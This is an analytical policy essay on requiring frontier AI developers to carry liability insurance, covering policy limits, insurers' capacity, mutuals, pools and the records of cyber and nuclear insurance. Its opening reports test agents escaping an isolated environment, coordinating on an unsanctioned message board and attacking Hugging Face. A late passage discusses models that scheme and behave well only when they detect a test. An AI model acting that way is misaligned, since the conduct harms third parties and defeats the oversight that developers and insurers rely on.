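In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate, and that about 700 carried out the attack. The damage came from a developer's own tests, not from a customer misusing a product.

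Whether an insurance duty would have applied depends on how it was drafted.

| The duty applies to | Would OpenAI have needed a policy? | Would the policy have had to cover the attack? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each model, from its public release | Only for models already released | No, if the models under test were unreleased |
| Each developer, from its first public release | Yes | Only if the law required cover for models under test |
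| Each developer, before it trains or tests a frontier model | Yes | Yes, if the law required cover for cyberattacks of this size |

A duty to insure that began at release would therefore not have covered the attack, or would have covered it only because OpenAI had released other models. A new company that had trained a powerful model but sold nothing would need no policy. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this gap for disclosure by requiring large developers to file a statement before they could "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model. Congress could require proof of insurance with the same filing.

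The Future of Life Institute's bill covers development and training, so OpenAI would not have been exempt just because its agents were still being tested. But the size of the loss also matters, and Baker Botts found in November that none of the incidents disclosed by leading AI developers had caused more than $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. Unless a court found a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, Hugging Face would have had to rely on ordinary law. Its claim would be easier than the one against the developer in the hacking example, because OpenAI ran the agents itself.

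Trout's definition might have covered the attack, because it includes events that could easily have caused catastrophic losses. Including such events would give insurers more incidents to learn from, but courts would have to decide how close an event had come to disaster before anyone knew which liability rule applied. It would be simpler to require a policy that also covers smaller losses, whatever rule makes the developer liable for them.

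California already requires manufacturers to have $5 million of insurance, a bond or proof that they can pay from their own resources before they test driverless cars on public roads. The same approach is harder with a frontier model, because nobody knows at the start of training what it will be able to do. If an annual policy covered all of a developer's models, the insurer would not have to price each one in advance. The developer could then be required to notify the insurer before it lets a new model use the internet or run other software, even in a test.

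## Setting the amount and finding insurers

Requiring insurance does little unless the amount is large enough to change how the insured party behaves and an insurer will sell the policy. For frontier AI developers, that amount may be far more than insurers now offer.

### How much cover changes a firm's decision

Consider again the firm with $2 billion in assets and a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The safety measure costs $50 million a year and reduces that chance to 0.4 per cent. Suppose the law makes the firm buy a $2 billion policy that pays out before the firm has to use its own assets, and the insurer can see whether the firm has adopted the measure. The measure then cuts the fair premium from $20 million to $8 million a year, which saves the firm $12 million. It saves another $12 million a year in expected payments from the firm's own assets. The total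 saving of $24 million is less than half the measure's cost, so the firm doesn't adopt it.

An uninsured firm would buy the measure only if it had about $8.3 billion to lose. With insurance, the insurer's money counts toward that sum along with the firm's own $2 billion, so the policy must provide about $6.3 billion. The table ignores the premium's small effect on the firm's assets.

| Policy limit | Yearly value of the measure to the firm | Does it pay to buy the measure? | Does the firm run an activity worth $60 million a year? | Most that victims can collect |
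| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No policy | $12 million | No | Yes | $2 billion |
| $2 billion | $24 million | No | Yes | $4 billion |
| $5 billion | $42 million | No | No | $7 billion |
| $7 billion | $54 million | Yes | No | $9 billion |
| $8 billion | $60 million | Yes | No | $10 billion |

In this example, an activity worth $60 million a year does more harm than good, and any insurance limit above $4 billion is enough to stop it. The limit must be more than $2 billion higher to make the firm careful. If the insurer can't observe care, raising the limit would let victims collect more, but the safety measure would still be worth $12 million to the firm at every limit in the table.

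To apply this to frontier AI, a legislator would need to know how much a precaution costs and how much it reduces the risk, and both numbers are mostly guesses. Suppose a precaution costs $100 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It is worth the cost to the developer and its insurer only if they would together lose at least $100 billion in a disaster. A developer from which victims could collect $200 billion would take the precaution without insurance. A subsidiary with $1 billion would need $99 billion of cover, which nobody sells.

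### What insurers sell today

Most American businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which pays for injuries and property damage they cause to others. Many insurers use standard wording written by a unit of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026 that unit has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes the two main ones. The wider clause applies to both bodily injury and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation, while the narrower one leaves bodily injury covered.

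More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a defendant could lose its insurance merely because a plaintiff alleged that AI played a part. But AIG, which also asked for permission, said it had no plans to use the exclusion, so the number of requests overstates how much cover insurers have already withdrawn. In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

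Many other policies don't mention AI, and insurers call this silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by 37 authors from insurers, brokers, AI developers and research groups, estimates that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. According to Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, this exposure is mainly in cyber, directors' liability, general liability and technology policies. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which led the report and employs Trout, sells AI insurance. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some industry figures dismiss such warnings as overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies.

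Silent cover helps with ordinary accidents. Trout notes that American courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favor, and that brokers expect existing policies to pay for most of the AI accidents seen so far. For catastrophes, however, he thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure.

A few insurers now sell policies written for AI, mostly to businesses that use it. Munich Re has sold one since 2018 that pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Its subsidiary HSB launched an AI liability policy for small businesses in March 2026. Armilla covers false or inaccurate output up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million in coverage. Mondaq's *Insuring AI* lists test records, performance monitoring and audit trails among the evidence that insurers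 ask for.

The developers' own insurance is larger but still small compared with their possible liabilities. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That figure is more than a year old, and OpenAI may have bought more cover since. In the worked example, a $300 million policy would add only $1.8 million a year to the value of the safety measure. EconoFact reports that some developers have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, and that Anthropic is paying part of its copyright settlement itself.

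Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at what that customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for claims such as copyright infringement. Businesses that rely on a model therefore bear most of the loss when it fails, while their own insurers are seeking permission to exclude AI from their coverage. People who aren't party to these contracts can still sue the developer for the full amount if the law makes it liable.

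### Thousands of claims from one failure

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. But he said they couldn't afford a mistake by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 businesses $10 million of cover each, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of a claim for the full amount. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, they will exceed $200 million in fewer than one year in 500. Suppose instead that all 1,000 businesses rely on the same AI model, which has a 1 per cent chance a year of a fault that causes a full claim from every business. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion at once about once a century. To be able to pay that,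 it needs roughly 50 times as much capital, and its investors will want a return on all of it.

Losses that arrive together in this way, called correlated losses, make insurance expensive even when everyone agrees on the average loss. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. According to Allen, generative AI failed three outright, including the criterion on the size of the largest possible loss. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across different kinds of insurance.

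Ordinary software carries some of the same risk. In 2024, one faulty CrowdStrike update disabled computers around the world. Allen argues that AI is harder to insure than cyberattacks, because a break-in at one company doesn't automatically spread to others that use the same software. The outage suggests that AI differs from other software only in how large this risk is.

Correlated claims also limit how much cover an insurer will sell to a developer. An insurer that offers a developer a $500 million policy may already insure hundreds of that developer's customers, and one fault could lead to claims on all of those policies. American insurers solved this problem for nuclear power by excluding reactor accidents from their other policies. Similar exclusions for AI could make insurers more willing to cover developers. But they would leave businesses without cover for AI losses if nobody then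 sold the developers a large policy that also paid for their customers' losses.

### What insurers could sell, and at what price

Trout asked insurers how much cover they might offer for catastrophic AI risks if the law required it. He concludes from their answers that a few might sell policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of about 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. He expects nobody would sell cover much beyond $500 million. The reported figure for OpenAI fits this estimate.

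That price is very high. Cyber insurance typically costs between 0.05 and 0.5 per cent of the limit, by Trout's figures, and American reactor operators pay about 0.2 per cent for their $500 million policies. A price of 10 per cent would cover one total loss every ten years if the insurer kept nothing for its costs. It reflects insurers' lack of knowledge about the risk as well as their fear of losses.

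His $20 billion ceiling for any one company is based on the largest existing policies. Single policies for airlines and nuclear operators reach the low billions, and some companies hold several. The insurance industry is not short of money, since American property and liability insurers hold about $1.1 trillion more than they expect to owe, but that capital has to cover claims on every house, car and factory they insure.

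At 6 to 10 per cent of its limit, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. That is about 0.4 to 0.6 per cent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026, but four to nearly seven times the annualized revenue that Trout reports for Mistral in 2025. Trout's prices are for much smaller policies, so the real price per dollar of cover could be different. It could be higher because insurers would have to risk more capital on one customer, or lower because an accident is less likely to use up a $2 billion policy than a $300 million one.

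A price this far above expected losses can shut out firms worth having. In the worked example, a firm that gains $150 million a year from its activity is worth having even without the measure. If a $2 billion policy is priced at 6 per cent, the firm pays $120 million in premiums, expects to lose $20 million of its own money, and keeps $10 million. At 10 per cent, the premium would be $200 million, which is more than the firm gains, so it gives up the activity.

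### A broad requirement or a deep one

Trout compares a law that imposes a modest duty on many companies with one that imposes a heavy duty on a few.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must insure | Many developers, and businesses that use AI | The few developers at the frontier |
| Against what | A wide range of harms, many of them small and frequent | Named catastrophic risks |
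| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Allowed | Forbidden for infrastructure failure, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and for widespread failures of AI agents |
| Who may insure | Anyone, including the developer's own captive | Only insurers with a high rating for financial strength, and no captives |

Trout expects insurers to compete to sell cover under a broad requirement, which would include smaller accidents as well as catastrophes. They could start with small policies and adjust their prices as claims came in. That works for frequent accidents, but insurers can't wait for catastrophes to learn how to price them. They would also exclude catastrophes if the law let them. Since developers already have cover for many smaller accidents, Trout thinks the broad requirement would make little difference to safety.

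The arithmetic supports Trout, since a $100 million policy adds only $600,000 a year to the value of the $50 million measure. But the broad version could help victims a good deal, which Trout did not set out to judge. A $100 million policy would have covered the Maldonado-Andino verdict more than five times over, and someone hurt by a small company with no assets may have no other source of compensation.

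The narrow version would give developers $2 billion of cover they don't have now, but that is less than a third of the $6.3 billion needed in the worked example. For a developer with $200 billion, it would add 1 per cent to what victims could collect. The premium alone therefore gives developers only a weak reason to change. Trout hopes that an insurer with $2 billion at risk on each of a few customers would study the danger closely and set conditions for cover.

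He would bar captives because they defeat this purpose. A captive belongs to the firm it insures, so it has no reason to question the parent's optimism. It also adds nothing to the parent's wealth. If the firm in the example moved $500 million of its $2 billion into a captive, victims could still collect only $2 billion. Allen reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored using captives, and that Microsoft, Meta and Google have used them for other risks. Trout adds that if the richest developers insured themselves, the others would have to find cover without them.

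A complete ban may go too far. Money in a captive, like a sum set aside for claims, can be safer from the parent's other creditors than money in the parent's own accounts. Captives also often buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers), which adds to the money the parent and captive already have for paying claims. A law could count only the part of a captive's cover that an independent reinsurer has agreed to pay.

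The rating rule addresses a related danger, that the insurer itself might be unable to pay claims. A weak insurer can sell cheap policies because it, too, can't lose more than it has. Trout suggests requiring insurers to have a grade of A or better from AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' finances.

### A mutual or a compulsory pool

If nobody will sell a $2 billion policy, the government can encourage developers to insure one another or compel insurers to take part. Trout would have the government threaten to compel insurers in order to get developers to insure one another.

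In the first arrangement, developers would own a mutual insurer together. American reactor operators own one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they set up after the Three Mile Island accident. A mutual returns its surplus to its members, so Trout expects it to cost them less. The mutual could also borrow engineers from its members, who know more about frontier models than any insurer does.

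A mutual has a stronger reason than an ordinary insurer to insist on precautions. In the worked example, an insurer with a $2 billion policy could refuse to cover the firm unless it bought the measure, but this would save the insurer only $12 million a year in expected claims. Both the insurer and the firm would be better off if the firm skipped the measure and paid $20 million more for its policy, and only the potential victims would lose. If the insurer is a mutual, its other members might lose too, because a disaster at one developer could drive customers away from all of them. If the other members expect such a disaster to cost them more than about $4.3 billion, the group is better off making the firm buy the measure.

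Paying for the first accident would be harder. If five developers each bought a $2 billion policy at an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the coverage, the mutual would collect $600 million to $1 billion a year. Even with no claims, saving enough for one full loss would take two years at the highest premium and more than three at the lowest. Until then, the mutual would depend on reinsurance or on capital from its members, which would be least dependable after a disaster that scared investors away from the whole industry.

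The compulsory alternative is a joint underwriting association, a pool in which many insurers share a risk that none wants to take alone. Regulators usually create such pools when the ordinary market has failed to supply cover. Five policies of $2 billion each would put at risk less than 1 per cent of American insurers' $1.1 trillion. Trout expects a pool to charge more than a mutual and do less to prevent accidents. Somebody would also have to set the price, and if it were too low, the insurers would recover their losses from homeowners and drivers, who would be subsidizing AI developers.

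### The cost of depending on one insurer

Either arrangement would probably leave a single insurer for catastrophic AI risks. Trout counts this as an advantage, because one insurer would keep the whole benefit of any safety research it paid for. But if developers must have a policy to operate, the insurer in effect decides who may build frontier AI. The risk of unfair exclusion is greatest with a mutual, because the developers who own it would profit from keeping a new rival out. A law could require the mutual to accept any developer that met published conditions, and let rejected applicants appeal to a regulator.

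Even fair rules would favor large companies. A premium equal to half a per cent of Anthropic's revenue could be more than a new company earns. Trout suggests that the required cover could rise with the scale of a developer's activity. That would help a small company that makes little use of its models, but it can still cause a large disaster, especially if it publishes a model for anyone to use.

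The most serious objection is that development might stop because nobody would sell the insurance. Insurers' refusal would be weak evidence of danger, since they turn down risks they can't estimate as well as risks they know to be bad. Some people would still welcome a halt because they think an activity too dangerous to insure is too dangerous to allow. Trout thinks that halting AI development for lack of insurance would be a defeat.

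The nuclear law avoids this outcome by requiring only as much insurance as the market will sell on reasonable terms. A similar rule for AI might now require $300 million to $500 million of insurance per developer, if Trout is right about capacity. In the worked example, that adds at most $3 million a year to the value of the measure. A legislature that refuses to risk a halt must therefore either accept a requirement that does little to make developers more careful, at least at first, or create the pool before the requirement takes effect.

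### The case for building a market first

Allen worries instead that American businesses will hesitate to use AI if they can't insure it. He thinks insurers' exclusions are becoming a harsher form of regulation than anything Congress has seriously considered. He contrasts this with China, where four ministries issued guidelines in March 2026 to expand insurance for AI and other favored technologies. AIUC has made a similar argument to investors and customers. It told Fortune (2025) that insurance pushes sellers of AI toward better practices and gives businesses a reason to adopt AI sooner.

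Allen makes four proposals:

- **A shared record of AI incidents.** Companies would report minor failures anonymously to a federal standards agency, as pilots report near misses, and a new law would require reports of severe ones in health care and critical infrastructure.
- **A joint working group of state and federal officials.** It would recommend how broad AI exclusions should be and map what businesses can't insure. It would also set a deadline for insurers to state whether each kind of policy covers AI.
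- **A government backstop for catastrophic losses.** It would pay only after private insurance and a fund paid for by the industry.
- **Licensed private bodies to verify AI systems.** Government agencies would also help develop common standards for them to apply.

The incident record comes first because the other proposals depend on its data. People who otherwise disagree also support it. For example, the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers can regulate AI well, want governments to make incident reporting compulsory.

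The fourth proposal is more contentious. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the verification model, paid for Allen's research. Connecticut adopted a version in June 2026 and may license up to five verifiers from July 2027. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that these verifiers would need a public license and that their staff could not own shares in the companies they check. Those rules would prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a verifier would still lose business by being stricter than its competitors.

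Verification could also weaken the liability that insurance is meant to cover. An Ohio bill would have courts presume that a verified developer is not liable for the kinds of harm the verifier had checked for. A victim could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as lying to the verifier. Part of the fall in premiums under such a law would come from victims winning fewer cases rather than from safer models.

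Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the market needs less help. They argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect separate AI policies to develop as cyber insurance did. Allen answers that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and most of his proposals are meant to prevent a similar wait for AI insurance.

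Allen and Trout are mostly concerned with different losses. Allen wants cover for the many businesses that use AI, while Trout sees little need to intervene in that market because buyers and sellers are already finding each other. Trout wants to require a handful of developers to insure against rare disasters, and their insurers will learn little about those disasters from records of chatbots misquoting refund policies. The existing market is also far from supplying the necessary sums. The $6.3 billion in the worked example is more than 120 times the limit of the largest AI policy for ordinary businesses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that limits in the billions are possible by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates.

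Before that happens, a law could require the few hundred million dollars of cover that insurers may be willing to sell now, and set a date by which developers must have formed a mutual able to provide $2 billion of cover for each of them. If they missed the date, a compulsory pool would provide the cover instead.

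## Whether insurers can price the risk and make developers safer

A $2 billion policy adds only 1 per cent to what a developer with $200 billion stands to lose. Such a policy will make the developer more careful only if the insurer inspects the company, sets conditions or charges less for good practice. Legal scholars call this regulation by insurance, and they have long disagreed about how often it works. Every policy also creates some moral hazard, where being insured makes the developer less careful, so an insurer improves safety only if it prevents more harm than this carelessness causes.

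### What an insurer can do, and what it has to know

In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff identify seven ways liability insurers regulate, including pricing, choosing customers, handling claims and paying for research. The table lists the methods most relevant to a dangerous technology, with examples mostly from Trout.

| Method | What the insurer has to know | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
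| Charge safer firms less | How far each precaution reduces expected claims, and which firms take it | Car insurers that track how customers drive |
| Leave part of each loss with the firm | How much the firm could really pay | Deductibles |
| Inspect | What good practice looks like | Nuclear insurers' visits to power plants |
| Make precautions a condition of cover | That the precaution helps, and whether the firm keeps it up | Cyber insurers that require a second proof of identity at login |
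| Refuse cover | Which firms are too dangerous to insure | Cyber insurers that turn down firms without basic security |
| Refuse a claim | What the firm did before the accident | Policies that exclude gross negligence |
| Pay for safety research | Which causes of accidents research might remove | Crash tests financed by car insurers |
| Lobby for stricter rules | Which precautions every firm should take | Insurers' campaign for compulsory airbags |

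Pricing requires the most knowledge from an insurer. In the worked example, the $50 million measure reduces the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. If the insurer wrongly thought the chance would fall only to 0.8 per cent, it would take $20 million off the premium for full cover, so the firm wouldn't buy the measure. An insurer that made the measure a condition of cover would need to know only that it was worth the $50 million.

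Refusing claims works badly in a compulsory scheme because it leaves victims unpaid. If the insurer had to pay victims first, it could recover little from a firm that lacks the money to reimburse it.

Insurers can make customers safer by monitoring them. Trout cites an American study of drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving in exchange for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30 per cent safer. But they had volunteered, and a company that has to admit an inspector may be less cooperative.

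### The case for insurers as regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that private insurers could do better than government at encouraging safe behavior in several areas. A condensed version for the Cato Institute gives their reasoning. A regulator has to find out what firms are doing, decide what they ought to do, and set the right penalty for falling short. Officials generally have no advantage in gathering this information, and their pay doesn't depend on results. An insurer needs much of the same information to set its prices, and it loses money when it gets them wrong.

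Ben-Shahar and Logue use home building as one example. Most buyers can't judge how well a house would withstand a storm or an earthquake, and the federal government leaves most building standards to states and towns. Property insurers have filled part of the gap by rating local building codes and pressing towns to enforce stricter ones.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds the example of factory work. In the 1910s American employers became liable for their workers' injuries whoever was at fault. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into the factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and labor law also changed in those two decades, so the whole decline can't be credited to insurers. Factory injuries were common enough that an inspector could soon see whether a new guard on a machine worked.

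Frontier AI would have an advantage that factories lacked, because a few firms would hold very large policies. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of their attention.

### Insurers compared with licensed auditors

Weil's July 2026 essay compares insurance with licensed private auditing, which Connecticut plans to try. Gillian Hadfield, who developed the idea, calls it a regulatory market. Its supporters argue that officials understand frontier models less well than the companies building them, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Weil agrees with both points but objects to letting developers choose and pay the auditor.

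An insurer that approves a dangerous developer has to pay the resulting claims, while an auditor that makes the same mistake may face no consequences for years. Weil would let the insurer hire an outside firm to do the technical work, since that firm would then answer to a client that loses money if the assessment is wrong.

Supporters of auditors often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for its tests. Weil replies that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building. Manufacturers pay today, but their customers want a mark they can trust because they are usually the people a faulty product would hurt. A company attacked by a rogue AI agent may never have bought anything from the agent's developer, so it may have no influence as a customer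 over how the developer is audited.

The supporters mainly answer that the state can revoke the license of any auditor that is too lenient. Weil thinks a government able to judge that would hardly need private auditors. This seems too strong, because officials could re-examine a few of an auditor's decisions in depth with far fewer experts than they would need to supervise every developer constantly. A law could also have the regulator assign auditors and pay them from a levy on the whole industry, which would remove the conflict of interest without involving insurers.

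Supporters could add that developers choose and pay their insurers too. Suppose an insurer sells the firm in the worked example a $2 billion policy, priced as if the firm had bought the safety measure when it hasn't. The insurer loses $12 million a year on average, but has a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a claim. Until a claim comes, it will look better run than a competitor that charged the right price and lost the customer, and the underwriter who made the mistake may have retired before anyone notices.

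Weil's argument works best for losses that are common enough to cost a careless insurer money within a few years. He concedes that premiums are unlikely to reflect extreme catastrophes, because an insurer that can't pay for them has no more at stake than a paid auditor. An insurer with a $2 billion policy loses $2 billion whether the accident costs $2 billion or $2 trillion, so it gains nothing from a precaution that would keep the smaller accident from becoming the larger one. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums don't reflect.

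### The disappointing record of cyber insurance

Abraham and Schwarcz have argued since 2022 that insurers regulate safety less often and less well than their admirers believe. One of their reasons, as Trout summarizes it, is that competitors can benefit from an insurer's work. If one insurer spends $5 million finding out how to make a customer safer, another can offer that safer customer a lower premium without spending anything on the research. Insurers can also face lawsuits over safety services they perform badly, which gives them a reason not to offer any.

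Cyber insurance is the critics' most detailed evidence. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security met with experts on how to expand the market. According to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, the hope was that insurers would learn from claims which defenses worked, give discounts to firms that used them, and update their requirements every year, much faster than a government could change its rules. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to make computer systems more secure.

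Cyber insurers began with very little data. A 2002 California law made companies report thefts of personal information, and the reports led to lawsuits. By 2015 a breached company spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people. Insurers could estimate these costs, so early policies mostly covered breaches of personal data. Companies did not have to report most other attacks and usually kept them quiet. A sharp rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, as Schwarcz and Wolff recount in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025).

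Insurers also found it hard to tell which companies were well protected. Most relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used two-step login while leaving some old accounts without it. Testing each company's security properly would have cost more, and brokers and customers pressed insurers to keep the process simple. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often paid as much as before.

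Finally, insurers sometimes limited what they could learn from attacks. After an attack, the insurer typically supplied lawyers to oversee the investigation, and some of them didn't want anyone to record which defenses had been missing, because victims might use the record in court. Trout, who defends insurance, agrees that lawyers sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that had been attacked.

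The worked example shows how an insurer can profit from fighting claims. Suppose the firm has $10 billion of cover and hasn't bought the safety measure, so expected claims are $100 million a year. If $5 million of legal work halved the victims' chance of winning, expected claims would fall by $50 million. The safety measure would then reduce them by only $30 million, from $50 million to $20 million, and would no longer be worth its cost. Strict liability leaves lawyers less to argue about, and a duty to report accidents makes it harder to hide what happened.

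*The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that insurers' ransom payments help hackers finance more attacks, which increases demand for insurance. Other scholars dispute that insurers deliberately encourage risk. An insurer that had just been surprised by ransomware claims would have had little reason to want more.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly form, and they have agreed on some basic defenses that every customer should have. He also points to their loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums), which was only 32.4 per cent in 2017, the year of two notorious worldwide attacks. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and then fell back. Trout blames the rise on the pandemic, when criminals exploited the sudden move to working from home. The pandemic can't be the full explanation if ransomware claims were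 already climbing in 2019.

A low loss ratio shows only that insurers charged enough to cover claims. They can make money even from careless customers, and Trout acknowledges that the totals are weak evidence of how well insurers priced each company's risk.

His better argument, which is close to Shavell's, is that even crude premiums discourage excessive activity if they rise with how much a company does. For AI, revenue would be a poor measure of activity. A developer that gives its model away may have almost no revenue, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test that earned OpenAI nothing. Premiums based on computing power and the number of running agents would match the risk more closely.

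### What nuclear insurers do differently

American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells reactor operators their first $500 million of liability cover, is the strongest example in favor of regulation by insurance. Trout describes its work using research by John Gudgel. The pool permanently employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect plants and share their reports and recommendations with the operators. The inspections produce an Engineering Rating Factor for each site, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium. The ratings agree reasonably well with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own reports and with a safety index that the industry normally keeps private, so the engineers seem to be measuring safety.

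The surcharge can't be a strong incentive, since even doubling a premium of about $1.1 million a year would hardly matter to a company that runs a large power station. An inspector has more influence because the operator isn't allowed to run the reactor without insurance.

The industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, goes further. It insures only members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident to inspect one another, and it uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. The institute relies mostly on peer pressure. But Trout recounts that when one company ignored its warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

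Nuclear insurers also seem to have judged a rare danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected about one accident with core damage for every 400 years of running a reactor. The latest government report at the time had estimated one in every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. However, insurers also charge extra for uncertainty, so the study may have overstated the accident rate they expected.

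Serious incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than 90%. Insurers, the institute and the federal regulator were all active during that time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to insurance. Trout himself says the regulator's power to revoke licenses remained essential. Insurance also had not prevented the earlier accident at Three Mile Island.

Frontier AI shares some of the conditions that helped nuclear insurers.

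| Condition | Large American reactors | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few customers with large policies | Yes | Yes, if the law requires large policies |
| One specialized liability insurer | Yes | No, unless developers or the government create one |
| Liability without proof of carelessness | Yes, for accidents that the regulator declares extraordinary | Mostly not |
| A federal regulator that can stop the activity | Yes | No |
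| Technology that changes slowly | Yes | No |
| Agreement on which precautions work | Largely | Little |
| Danger that starts at a known site | Yes | Not once a developer has published its model |

A law could supply the first four conditions, though one of them carries a risk. Courts applying a negligence rule often judge a company by what the rest of its industry does. Trout points out that a single insurer covering every developer might then resist safety research, because a higher standard would make all its customers easier to sue. Strict liability would remove that reason to resist. But no law can slow the technology to the pace of reactor design or create agreement about precautions, and cyber insurers lacked both conditions.

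### Pricing without a history of losses

Weil thinks critics exaggerate how much insurers need data on past losses. Insurers covered satellite launches before any satellite had been lost, and reactors before any had melted down. Weil argues that an insurer can choose a price it is willing to accept without knowing the exact probability of a disaster, and that it can set the price high when it knows little about the risk.

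An insurer with no claims to study can model the causes of an accident instead. Suppose it estimates that criminals will get past a model's safeguards 20 times a year in serious attempts to cause harm, that one in 100 of those attempts will lead to a successful attack, and that one successful attack in 20 will cause a $2 billion claim. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of about 1 per cent a year. If better safeguards reduced the 20 cases to eight, the chance would fall to about 0.4 per cent. (All the figures are invented.)

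The insurer could check the first number by paying experts to attack the model (red-teaming), which Trout notes is much cheaper than testing a nuclear plant to destruction. The other two numbers would be mostly guesses. If each of the three could be wrong by a factor of three, the true chance might be anywhere from about one in 2,700 to about one in four. But the better safeguards would cut the risk by 60 per cent wherever it lay in that range, so an insurer may be able to tell which of two developers is safer without knowing how dangerous either is.

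Insurers' uncertainty about the risk can even increase a firm's reward for care, because the same percentage discount saves more when the premium is higher. A fair premium for a $2 billion policy would be $20 million a year, and cutting it by 60 per cent would save the firm $12 million. At the 6 per cent of the limit that insurers told Trout they might charge, the premium would be $120 million, and the same percentage cut would save $72 million, more than the measure costs. Weil similarly compares the extra charge for uncertainty to a tax on being hard to evaluate. The higher premium encourages care only if the insurer trusts the test results enough to give the discount, and if no competitor offers the low price without asking for tests.

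Insurers can correct such estimates only slowly as they gain experience. Even if each of five developers had a 1 per cent chance of disaster a year, a decade without one would be more likely than not, so an insurer could learn little from it about whether its customers were careful.

Insurers have done worst with dangers they hadn't thought about. Before the September 11 attacks, American insurers usually included terrorism coverage in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price per dollar of coverage at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Life insurers came through COVID-19 fairly well because they had long modeled epidemics, while business-interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. Trout concludes that governments should make insurers work through hypothetical AI disasters, as a federal program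 already does for terrorism.

Risks are harder to model when they come from people who adapt. Hackers change their methods when their targets improve their defenses, so last year's claims can mislead insurers. Schwarcz and Wolff add that people may not know after an attack that AI wrote the malicious software, so the insurer learns nothing about the model from the claim. Trout expects adversaries to matter less for AI than for cybersecurity because many AI accidents will be simple mistakes, but he makes an exception for AI systems that scheme against their developers. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test would defeat red-teaming, which is the insurer's best substitute for a history of losses.

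### What an underwriter could see, and when the price should change

Weil lists three things an underwriter could examine before any accident: the computing power used to train a model, the results of tests of its abilities and safety, and how widely the developer uses or sells it. An underwriter could also check fairly easily whether the developer had published the model and whether its agents could run software or reach the internet. It is much harder to see whether staff follow the rules for isolating a model during a test.

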